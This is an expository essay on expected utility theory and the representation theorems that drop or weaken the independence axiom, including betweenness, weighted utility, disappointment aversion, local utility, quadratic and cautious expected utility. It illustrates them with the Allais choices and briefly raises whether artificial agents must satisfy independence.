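# Representation Theorems Without the Independence Axiom, and What They Imply for Artificial Agents

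## What the independence axiom adds to the expected utility theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where the possible results of each option have known probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent acts as if it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this form in 1738. Its modern justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out their theory in 1944 and published the proof in 1947. They showed that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, called axioms. A proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms amount to maximizing a function of a certain form is called a representation theorem.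 The usual modern version of their theorem has four axioms, of which independence is the most disputed.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In the theory, an agent has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that includes everything that matters to the agent. A sure thing is a lottery with one possible outcome. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means that one or the other holds. The mixture XpZ is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z may themselves be lotteries, but only the final probabilities count. For example, a coin flip for a ticket with a 20% chance of $100 is the same lottery as a 10% chance of $100.

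Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and still cannot after a small raise in the Oslo salary, violates it. They have no preference between the original jobs, but they are not indifferent either, because if they were, the raise would make them prefer the Oslo job.

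If an agent's preferences are transitive, and it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker who likes sweet coffee but wants to cut down on sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so the drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three, which makes the preferences cyclic.

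Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries with X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. Suppose a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Then no mixture of two bars and death is better than one bar for certain, so continuity fails.

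The fourth axiom is independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose someone would rather win a week in the mountains than a week by the sea. They should then also prefer a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of the mountain week and a 90% chance of an umbrella to a ticket with a 10% chance of the seaside week and a 90% chance of the same umbrella.

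Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, sets out the usual defence of this axiom using a coin toss. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. The coin lands tails with probability 1 − p, in which case the agent gets Z whatever it chose. Before the toss, the agent must say whether it wants X or Y on heads. Its choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it would prefer X, so it should name X in advance. The weak point is the assumption that what the agent wants on heads does not depend on what it would have received on tails. Machina describes how it might. If tails would have brought something splendid, heads is a disappointment, and the agent might not want to take a further risk. If tails would have brought almost nothing, heads is already good luck, and the same agent might be willing to gamble. Much of the argument over independence is about whether such an attitude is reasonable.

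### The theorem and the step that needs independence

Write X(o) for the probability of outcome o in lottery X. For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all X and Y,

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)Y(o).

The expectation of a function v represents the same preferences as the expectation of u if and only if v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b, so only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary.

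*Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988) explains how this u differs from Bernoulli's utility. Bernoulli started from a measure of how much a person values each level of wealth and then assumed that the person should maximize its expectation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and derived the expectation, and their theorem does not concern strength of feeling. For Bernoulli, the amount halfway in utility between $0 and $100 is the amount where the gain from $0 feels equal to the further gain to $100. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the amount that the agent would exchange for a fifty-fifty lottery between $0 and $100.

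The proof is easiest to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, with B ≻ W, and let BpW be the lottery that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. Independence implies that the agent always prefers a higher p. Continuity then implies that for each outcome o there is exactly one p at which the agent is indifferent between BpW and having o for certain. Call that probability u(o). For example, suppose the best outcome is $5 million and the worst is $0, so that u($5M) = 1 and u($0) = 0. If the agent would exchange $1 million for a 95% chance of $5 million, but not for any smaller chance, then u($1M) = 0.95.

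The next step is to replace the $1 million in a lottery with the equivalent 95% chance of $5 million. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of $1 million, a 30% chance of $5 million and a 20% chance of nothing becomes a lottery between $5 million and nothing. The chance of $5 million is now 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.775, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Doing the same to every lottery turns the agent's ranking into a ranking by expected utility.

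The substitution is legitimate only if swapping one part of a lottery for something equally good leaves the whole equally good, that is, if X ~ Y implies XpZ ~ YpZ. Fishburn proves this by contradiction from the independence axiom, which is stated only for strict preference. Suppose X ~ Y and both are better than Z, but YpZ ≻ XpZ. Then mixing a little of Z into Y gives a slightly worse lottery Y′ for which Y′pZ ~ XpZ. But Y′ is worse than Y and therefore worse than X, so by independence XpZ ≻ Y′pZ, which contradicts the indifference. The other cases are similar.

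The proof uses independence twice. The first use is to show that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, but a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance, is enough for this. Lottery X stochastically dominates lottery Y if, for every outcome level, X is at least as likely as Y to reach that level or a better one, and for some level it is more likely. Let BpW be the lottery that gives the best outcome B with probability p and the worst outcome W otherwise. An agent that always prefers the dominating lottery will rank these lotteries correctly, by p, and hardly anyone defends preferences that violate dominance. The second use is to replace each outcome in a lottery with a BpW lottery that the agent considers equally good. This substitution makes the value of a lottery a sum of terms, each proportional to a probability, and it requires independence or something close to it.

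### What remains without independence

An agent whose preferences violate independence can still have a function to maximize. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a representation theorem that does not assume independence, and *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) restates it. Let the options be points in a connected region of ordinary n-dimensional space, meaning a region in one piece. If the agent's preferences over them are complete, transitive and continuous, then there is a continuous function V such that X ≿ Y exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y). Lotteries over a fixed finite set of outcomes form such a region, since each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its probabilities.

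Continuity in Debreu's theorem is a stronger condition than the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom of the same name. It requires that if a sequence of lotteries converges to X, and each lottery in the sequence is at least as good as Y, then X is at least as good as Y (and likewise with "at most"). This applies to sequences that approach X from any direction, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom covers only approach along the line between two lotteries. Some such condition is necessary. An agent that first compares the chances of death, and considers candy bars only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences that also satisfy independence. But Debreu also showed that no real-valued function can represent this kind of lexicographic ordering, which applies its criteria in strict order of priority.

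Debreu's V is a weaker thing than expected utility in two respects. It is ordinal: any increasing transformation of V represents the same preferences, so the size of a difference in V means nothing. And it need not be linear in the probabilities, even after a transformation. For three outcomes, with p₁ the chance of the worst and p₃ the chance of the best, consider an agent that maximizes

V = ½p₃ − √p₁.

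The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They respect stochastic dominance, because V rises whenever probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one. But the first 1% chance of the worst outcome lowers V by 0.1, while an increase from 89% to 90% lowers it by only about 0.005. For an expected utility maximizer, both increases would lower expected utility by the same amount.

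Machina uses a diagram that shows the difference, with p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis. The middle outcome has the remaining probability, 1 − p₁ − p₃, so every lottery over the three outcomes is a point in a triangle. The origin represents getting the middle outcome for certain, the right-hand corner the worst, and the top corner the best. Moving up or to the left always leads to a lottery that stochastically dominates the starting one. The agent's indifference curves are the lines in the triangle that connect lotteries it regards as equally good.

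For an expected utility maximizer, these curves are straight and parallel. If X ~ Y, the agent can swap X for Y inside any mixture of the two, so every point on the segment between them is equally good and the curve is straight. Mixing both with a third lottery Z in the same proportion shrinks the segment towards Z but keeps its direction. By independence, the ends of the shrunken segment are also equally good, so the curve through them is parallel to the first. The slope of every curve is the utility gap between the worst and middle outcomes divided by the gap between the middle and the best, and a steeper slope means greater aversion to risk. One indifference curve therefore determines the agent's preferences over the whole triangle. Debreu's theorem, by contrast, allows curves that bend, converge or spread apart, as long as they do not cross. For example, the curves of the agent with V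 = ½p₃ − √p₁ are steep near the left edge and flatten towards the right.

### The Allais choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953 with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. The version in dollars has four lotteries. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
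|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 is a sure $1 million. L2 offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 offers an 11% chance of $1 million, and L4 offers a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. They take the certain million when it is available, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

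No utility function fits both choices. If an expected utility maximizer prefers L1 to L2, then

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0).

If it prefers L4 to L3, then

0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides gives

0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M),

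which is the reverse of the earlier inequality. The argument holds for every u, so no degree of risk aversion about money can account for the pattern. The table shows why. Within each pair, the 89 tickets in the last column pay the same whichever lottery the agent picks, and on the other 11 tickets L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

In the triangle, the line from L1 to L2 and the line from L3 to L4 both have a slope of 10. If the agent's indifference lines are parallel and steeper than that, it chooses L1 and L3. If they are parallel and flatter, it chooses L2 and L4. The common choices, L1 and L4, need curves that are steep at the left of the triangle and flatter at the right, which Machina calls "fanning out". The function ½p₃ − √p₁ has such curves and yields these choices. Its value is 0 for L1 and −0.05 for L2, and about −0.94 for L3 and −0.90 for L4.

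The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, himself chose L1 and L4 when he first saw the problem, but on reflection decided he had made a mistake. But Machina cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects read arguments for and against the expected utility answer and did not shift predominantly towards it. It is also unclear how common the pattern is. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the finding "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenters present plain probabilities instead of a gamble in stages.

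Allais also described the common-ratio effect, in which people prefer the safer of two prizes but switch to the larger, riskier one after both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Machina reports that experiments have found a systematic tendency of this kind too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares tests that ask people to choose between lotteries with tests that ask them to put a value on each. These findings matter a good deal for psychology and economics, but less for the question of rationality, which is whether an agent that settled on the Allais preferences after reflection would be making an error.

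### Three versions of independence

Stochastic dominance does not convict such an agent. L1 is more likely than L2 to yield at least $1 million, but L2 is more likely to yield $5 million, so neither dominates the other, and the same holds for L3 and L4. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences as rational, accepts stochastic dominance. An argument against them has to establish some form of independence, and three forms need to be kept apart. Each applies to all lotteries X, Y and Z and all p above 0 and below 1:

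- Weak strict-preference version: if X ≻ Y, then it is not the case that YpZ ≻ XpZ.
- Strong strict-preference version: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ.
- Biconditional version: X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.

The theorem above uses the strong strict-preference version, and "independence" without qualification refers to that version. The weak version rules out only a reversal of preference, and Gustafsson notes that it is too weak to yield expected utility even with the other three axioms. Consider an agent that compares chances of winning a single prize. It prefers higher chances to lower ones above one half, but is indifferent among all chances of one half or less. It prefers the prize for certain to an 80% chance of it. Mixing each of these equally with no prize gives a 50% and a 40% chance, between which the agent is indifferent. Mixing never reverses its preferences, so it satisfies the weak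 version. Its preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, yet it does not maximize expected utility. It also ignores stochastic dominance among the low chances, and Gustafsson uses a dominance condition to argue from the weak version to the strong one.

The biconditional version implies the strong one, and also implies that if X ~ Y, then XpZ ~ YpZ. Given completeness, transitivity and continuity, the strong version also implies the biconditional one, by the argument Fishburn uses to prove the theorem. The difference matters when someone defends the axioms one at a time or doubts one of the other three.

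In the Allais case, the agent chooses L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. Let X be a sure $1 million and Y a 10/11 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing. Then L1 and L2 are X and Y, each mixed at p = 0.11 with a sure $1 million, and L3 and L4 are X and Y, each mixed at the same p with nothing. If the agent prefers X to Y, choosing L4 over L3 violates even the weak version. If it prefers Y to X, choosing L1 over L2 violates it. But an agent can make both choices without having either preference. If it is indifferent between X and Y, or cannot compare them, the choices violate the biconditional version but, as Gustafsson observes, neither of the strict ones. In every case, the choices violate a separate principle, which Gustafsson calls independence for constant outcomes. Under this principle, if two lotteries share a common part, replacing that part with the same alternative in both should not reverse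 the preference between them.

An agent that violates independence but satisfies the other axioms, with continuity in Debreu's sense, still maximizes some function V. But V could be almost any continuous function, so an observer who knows only that V exists can predict very little about what the agent will do. This raises the question of which weaker conditions could replace independence and still give V a definite form. A second question is whether a capable artificial agent must satisfy independence. Some philosophers argue that any agent that violates it can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The prediction that advanced AI systems will become expected utility maximizers also appears to rest on independence.

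## Theorems that replace independence with a weaker condition on mixtures

Without independence, Debreu's theorem allows an agent's function V to have almost any shape. In the 1980s, economists looked for weaker axioms that would fix the form of V but still allow the Allais choices. For agents with transitive preferences, Chew and Epstein (1989) distinguish two main approaches. One keeps betweenness, a consequence of independence that concerns only mixtures of the two lotteries the agent is comparing. The other leads to rank-dependent utility, which weights each outcome by its probability and its rank from best to worst.

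### Betweenness

An agent's preferences satisfy betweenness if a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better or below the worse of them. Independence implies betweenness. Suppose X ≻ Y. With Y as the third lottery, independence gives XpY ≻ YpY, and YpY is Y. Using X as the third lottery similarly gives X ≻ XpY. Betweenness is therefore independence restricted to cases where the third lottery is X or Y.

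This allows the Allais choices. As before, let X be the sure $1 million and Y the 10/11 chance of $5 million. L1 is X, and L2 is a mixture of X and Y, so an agent that satisfies betweenness and prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer X to Y. But L3 is a mixture of X with a third lottery, a certainty of nothing, and L4 is a mixture of Y with that same lottery. Betweenness does not require the agent to rank L3 and L4 the way it ranks X and Y, so the agent can prefer L4 to L3.

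Dekel (1986) proved the representation theorem for these preferences in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*. Dekel uses a slightly stricter form of the axiom: if X ≻ Y, every mixture of the two lies strictly between them, and if X ~ Y, every mixture is exactly as good as both. The other assumptions are mild. Preferences are complete and transitive, and there is a best outcome B and a worst outcome W. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If a gamble has two possible outcomes and one of them is B or W, replacing the other with a better outcome improves the gamble.

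For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u(o, v), increasing in how good the outcome o is and continuous in v, with u(B, v) = 1 and u(W, v) = 0, such that the value V(X) of each lottery is the only number v between 0 and 1 that solves

Σ u(o, v)X(o) = v.

The left side is an expected utility, but the utility function depends on v, the value that the equation is supposed to determine, so economists call this implicit expected utility. The value v is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between X and BvW, the lottery that gives B with probability v and W otherwise. The agent has one utility function for each level of value and uses it to decide whether a lottery is above or below that level. In ordinary expected utility theory, all these functions are the same.

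### Why the indifference curves are straight

Dekel's proof is long. Akita's *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences* (2024) gives a short one that also shows where the different utility functions come from.

The first step is to show that indifference curves are straight, meaning that any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Suppose X ~ Y, and let Z be worse than both. Mixing a little of Z into Y gives a lottery Y′ slightly worse than Y, so X ≻ Y′, and by betweenness any mixture of X and Y′ ranks between them. As the amount of Z shrinks to zero, this mixture approaches the corresponding mixture of X and Y, which by continuity is at most as good as X and at least as good as Y. Since X and Y are equally good, so is the mixture. If nothing is worse than X and Y, a similar argument works with a better Z.

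For any level v, the lotteries divide into those at least as good as BvW and those worse than it. Betweenness makes both sets convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Since the sets also do not overlap, a flat boundary can separate them, by a standard theorem of geometry. This boundary is a line in the triangle of three-outcome lotteries, and with more outcomes it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane. A hyperplane is the set of points where some linear function takes a constant value, and a linear function of the probabilities is the expectation of some utility function. If that utility function is scaled to equal 1 at B and 0 at W, then BvW and every lottery exactly as good as it have an expected utility of v. Repeating the construction at every level gives the whole function u(o, v).

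This argument does not link the boundary at one level to the boundary at another. The boundaries cannot cross, because a lottery at the crossing would have two values, but they need not be parallel. Independence makes them parallel, so one boundary determines all the others. If an agent satisfies only betweenness, we can infer from its indifference between two lotteries that it is indifferent among all lotteries on the line through them, but little else about its preferences.

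Dekel's theorem keeps much of the convenience of expected utility. For money prizes, the agent respects stochastic dominance exactly when u(o, v) increases with o at every level v. If u(o, v) is also concave in o at every level, the agent is risk-averse, meaning it never gains from spreading out the prizes without changing their average.

### Weighted utility and disappointment aversion

Two special cases give u(o, v) a definite form. The economist Soo Hong Chew axiomatized weighted utility in 1983. Each outcome has a utility u(o) and a positive weight w(o), and the value of a lottery is

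V(X) = Σ w(o)u(o)X(o) / Σ w(o)X(o).

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and V is expected utility. An outcome with a large weight counts as if it were more probable than it is, but how much more depends on the other outcomes in the lottery. The rule fits Dekel's scheme because its indifference curves are straight. V(X) = v exactly when Σ w(o)[u(o) − v]X(o) = 0, the form Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) use in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, and for a fixed v this equation is linear in the probabilities.

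In the Allais lotteries, an agent might have utilities of 0 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.3 for $5 million, with a weight of 5 on winning nothing and 1 on each prize.

| Lottery | Σ w(o)u(o)X(o) | Σ w(o)X(o) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: sure $1M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2: 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% nothing | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.981 |
| L3: 11% $1M, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 4.56 | 0.0241 |
| L4: 10% $5M, 90% nothing | 0.13 | 4.60 | 0.0283 |

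The agent chooses L1 and L4, as many people do. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose L2 and L4, so the weights change only the first choice. The agent treats the 1% chance of getting nothing in L2 as if it were 4.8%. But one more percentage point hardly matters when getting nothing is already likely, because the agent treats the 89% chance in L3 as 97.6% and the 90% chance in L4 as 97.8%.

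The slopes in the triangle show the same result. The indifference line at value v has a slope of (1 + 4v)/0.3, which is 16.7 for the line through the sure million and about 3.7 for the line through L4. The lines from L1 to L2 and from L3 to L4 both have a slope of 10, so the indifference line through the sure million is steeper than the line from L1 to L2, while the one through L4 is flatter than the line from L3 to L4. Extended beyond the triangle, all the indifference lines meet at a single point below and to the left of it. Any two of them determine that point and therefore all the others, so an observer needs one more indifference line to work out the rest under weighted utility than under expected utility.

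For this agent, Dekel's u(o, v) gives $1 million a utility of 0.94 at the level of the sure million and 0.79 at the level of L4, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1. An expected utility maximizer picks L1 and L3 if its utility for $1 million is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and L2 and L4 if it is below. The weighted-utility agent's value is above that threshold when it compares the good lotteries, L1 and L2, and below it when it compares the poor ones, L3 and L4, so it picks L1 and L4.

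The other special case is disappointment aversion, due to Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*. Here an outcome has extra weight only if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, so that it would disappoint the agent. The theory adds a single number β to expected utility, and disappointing outcomes have weight 1 + β where others have weight 1. If β is 0, this is expected utility, and positive values can produce the Allais choices. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that the value of a lottery is the level v at which

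expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment,

where elation is the amount by which the utility of the outcome exceeds v, and disappointment the amount by which it falls short. For an even chance of utility 0 or 1, expected utility is 0.5. With β = 1, the equation is ½(1 − v) = 2 × ½v, and the value falls to 1/3.

With the Allais utilities above and β = 4, Gul's rule gives the four lotteries the values in the table, because getting nothing is the only disappointing outcome in any of them. The two theories assign different values to lotteries better than a sure million. In an even chance of $1 million or $5 million, the smaller prize is disappointing, so Gul's rule gives the lottery a value of 1.05. Weighted utility gives it 1.15, because it attaches its extra weight to getting nothing. In this example, the indifference lines under weighted utility become steeper all the way to the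 top of the triangle, while those under Gul's rule are steepest at the line through the sure million and become flatter above it.

Gul's theory covers only money. Bellini and colleagues extend it to outcomes such as a rejected manuscript or a failed medical treatment, where disappointment seems at least as important. They also replace Gul's axiom with one about hedging. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and W disappoints in the same circumstances as X. Mixing W with X offers no protection, because they disappoint together, but mixing W with Y may offer some. A disappointment-averse agent should therefore like the mixture with Y at least as much as the mixture with X. Here a mixture averages the utilities of two prospects in each circumstance, which differs from tossing a coin to choose between them. An agent can value such hedging and still be indifferent to tossing a coin between equally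 good prospects, as betweenness requires.

### Liking and disliking mixtures

Betweenness combines two conditions that can hold separately. Preferences are quasiconvex if a mixture is never better than the better of the two lotteries, so the agent never strictly gains by tossing a coin between them. Preferences are quasiconcave if a mixture is never worse than the worse of the two, so the agent never loses by tossing a coin between equally good options, and may prefer to. In the triangle, indifference curves that become flatter from left to right represent quasiconvex preferences, and curves that become steeper represent quasiconcave ones.

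The agent that ranks lotteries by V = ½p₃ − √p₁, where p₁ is the chance of the worst outcome and p₃ the chance of the best, dislikes mixtures. It is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 4% chance of the worst and a 40% chance of the best, since both have value 0. But a fair coin toss between them gives a 2% chance of the worst and a 20% chance of the best, so its value is about −0.04.

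A person can have an ordinary reason to dislike mixtures. Someone who likes a ski trip and a beach trip equally may dislike a coin toss between them if they must pack before the coin lands, because no suitcase suits both. With any given suitcase, the person could be maximizing expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. Because they choose the best suitcase for the probabilities they face, the value they assign to a lottery is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. Dekel notes that expected utility maximizers who must act before the uncertainty resolves will in general have quasiconvex preferences over lotteries.

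Betweenness combines quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity, which are useful for different reasons. The usual proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, needs quasiconcavity. Many games have an equilibrium only if players randomize. If a player's preferences are strictly quasiconvex, a randomized strategy is worse than at least one of the pure strategies in it, so the player will refuse to use it. Together with risk aversion, quasiconcavity also ensures that an investor's demand for an asset does not jump when conditions change slightly. Quasiconvexity matters for consistency over time. Dekel cites a result by the economist Jerry Green that it is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency. Chew and colleagues describe Green's argument that an agent that likes to randomize can be led through a series of choices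 to a lottery that is stochastically dominated by its starting position. Betweenness is the weakest condition that guarantees both properties, which is Dekel's main theoretical reason for adopting it.

Betweenness does less well as a description of people. Chew and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Coombs and Huang that found violations of betweenness in 45% of cases, 59% of them toward strict quasiconcavity and 41% toward strict quasiconvexity. In an experiment by Chew and Waller, subjects chose among lotteries over three amounts. When the amounts were 0, 40 and 100, 32% of the response patterns were quasiconcave and none were quasiconvex. When they were −100, −40 and 0, 11% were quasiconcave and 21% were quasiconvex. The overall rate of violations was no higher than random answers would produce, so the evidence for a systematic pattern is this shift from gains to losses, which is only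 suggestive with 56 observations.

### Local utility functions

The most permissive of these theories has no axiom about mixtures at all. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, started from the observed violations of independence and asked how much of expected utility analysis depends on the axiom. The only substantial assumption, apart from completeness and transitivity, is that V is smooth, so that small changes in the probabilities have effects that are approximately linear. A smooth curve looks straight from close up, and a preference that is linear in the probabilities is an expected utility preference. So for each lottery X there is a local utility function u(o; X) such that, for any lottery Y close to X,

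V(Y) − V(X) ≈ Σ u(o; X)[Y(o) − X(o)].

In the triangle, the local utility function at X corresponds to a set of parallel straight lines with the slope of the agent's indifference curve at X. For the agent with V = ½p₃ − √p₁, the local utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes are −1/(2√p₁), 0 and ½. At a 1% chance of the worst outcome, these are −5, 0 and ½. At a 25% chance they are −1, 0 and ½, so the agent is much less averse to adding risk. (At p₁ = 0 the function is not smooth, and no local utility exists.)

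Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains how to use these local approximations to draw conclusions about all choices. Two distant lotteries can be compared by following a path between them and adding up the small changes in V. If V rises at every step, the last lottery is better than the first. It follows that the agent always respects stochastic dominance if and only if every local utility function is increasing, and is averse to risk everywhere if and only if every local utility function is concave. These results generalize those of expected utility theory, where the same conditions apply to a single utility function.

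Smoothness alone predicts little, so Machina also assumes that when one lottery stochastically dominates another, the local utility function at the better lottery is at least as risk-averse as the one at the worse lottery. Under this hypothesis, indifference curves fan out, as the Allais choices suggest. Machina shows that the hypothesis also accounts for the common-ratio effect and for a discrepancy in measurements of utility. In a standard method, researchers ask people what sure amounts they would exchange for gambles with a fixed chance p of the higher prize. An expected utility maximizer's answers would give the same utility function for every p, but in experiments a higher p has tended to give a higher curve.

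This approach does not cover every agent that satisfies betweenness. Dekel constructed continuous preferences that satisfy the axiom but cannot be represented by any smooth V. Gul's preferences are not smooth either, because the weight of an outcome jumps when it becomes disappointing. Conversely, Machina's agents need not satisfy betweenness, since they may like mixtures, dislike them, or like them in some parts of the triangle and dislike them in others.

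### Quadratic utility

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and the next simplest function is quadratic in them. Chew and colleagues found the corresponding axiom, which they call mixture symmetry. In its strong form, it requires that if X ~ Y, then XpY ~ YpX for every p. For example, an agent might draw a ball from an urn of red and blue balls and receive X or Y depending on the colour. If X and Y are equally good, the agent should not care which colour gives which outcome. But it may still prefer the draw to X itself, or X to the draw. Mixture symmetry is therefore weaker than betweenness, which requires the draw to be exactly as good as X.

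The corresponding formula is

V(X) = Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(oᵢ, oⱼ)X(oᵢ)X(oⱼ),

where φ assigns a number to each pair of outcomes and the order of the pair does not matter. One can think of it as drawing two outcomes independently from the lottery, scoring the pair, and taking the average score. If φ is just the average of two utilities, V is expected utility. The formula satisfies the axiom because, when one subtracts V(YpX) from V(XpY), the cross terms cancel and leave (2p − 1)[V(X) − V(Y)], which is zero when X and Y are equally good.

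The converse holds only with a qualification, because mixture symmetry does not rule out straight indifference curves. V may therefore be quadratic for some lotteries and satisfy betweenness for others. Chew and colleagues prove that if preferences are continuous, respect stochastic dominance and have at least one flat indifference set, mixture symmetry allows up to three regions. Among the best lotteries, V is quadratic and the agent likes mixtures. In the middle, V satisfies betweenness. Among the worst, V is quadratic again but the agent dislikes mixtures. One or both of the outer regions may be empty. This order matches the direction of the shift in Chew and Waller's data, where mixing was more popular among gains than among losses.

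Quadratic utility also separates an agent's attitude to mixtures from its attitude to risk. The product of two expected utilities is quadratic in the probabilities and quasiconcave, while the sum of one expected utility and the square of another is quadratic and quasiconvex. If the utility functions are positive, increasing and concave, the agent is averse to risk in both cases. An agent can therefore be averse to risk and still like to toss a coin between two equally good lotteries.

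### Cautious expected utility

Many violations of independence involve an option with no risk. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) builds a theory on this observation, using an axiom from Dillenberger's earlier work called negative certainty independence. The axiom requires that if a lottery X is at least as good as a sure amount s, then XpZ is at least as good as the same mixture of s and Z, for every Z and p. Mixing can only make the sure amount less attractive relative to X, because it removes the certainty. An agent that prefers the sure amount to X may therefore reverse its preference after mixing, as in the Allais choices, but an agent that prefers X may not.

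With completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money over less, the axiom is equivalent to the following representation. The agent has a set of utility functions over money. For each function v in the set, it works out the certainty equivalent of the lottery, c(X, v), which is the sure amount with the same expected utility. The value of the lottery is the smallest of these:

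V(X) = inf c(X, v), over all v in the set.

The agent acts as if it were unsure how to value a risk and chose the most cautious valuation. Someone offered an even chance of $10,000 or nothing might find any value between $3,500 and $4,500 plausible, and so pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution never lowers the value of a sure amount.

Two utility functions are enough to produce the common-ratio effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8 on a problem where subjects choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The first function gives the lower certainty equivalent for the 80% chance of $4,000, $2,904, so the agent takes the sure $3,000. The second function gives the lower certainty equivalents for the two smaller chances,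 $530 for the chance of $3,000 and $535 for the chance of $4,000, so the agent chooses the chance of $4,000. More than half of the subjects in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment made this pair of choices.

The axiom implies that preferences are quasiconcave, so the agent never ranks a mixture of equally good lotteries below those lotteries. It also implies that the agent is indifferent between a lottery and any mixture of it with its certainty equivalent. In the triangle, the indifference curve through the certain middle outcome is straight and is the steepest, while the others may become steeper from left to right. This rules out Machina's hypothesis that curves fan out across the whole triangle, except in the limiting case of expected utility. It still allows fanning out in the lower right, where most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues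 also cite several experiments in which Allais-type choices became much rarer when neither option was certain, which favours their axiom over theories in which certainty has no special role.

Gul's theory with a positive β satisfies both this axiom and betweenness, while Chew's weighted utility in general satisfies only betweenness. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) shows that for agents that satisfy both axioms, the cautious set can consist of the utility functions in Dekel's theorem, one for each level of value. One can then rank lotteries by their smallest certainty equivalents under the functions in this set, without solving an equation that has the unknown value on both sides.

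Cautious preferences can arise from incomplete ones. Suppose an agent satisfies independence but cannot compare some lotteries. It can complete its preferences by choosing a sure amount over a lottery unless it already ranks the lottery at least as high. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, exactly one completion follows this rule, and that it has the cautious form. So an agent whose original preferences satisfy independence can violate it in its choices because of how it fills in the missing comparisons.

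### Geometric rationality

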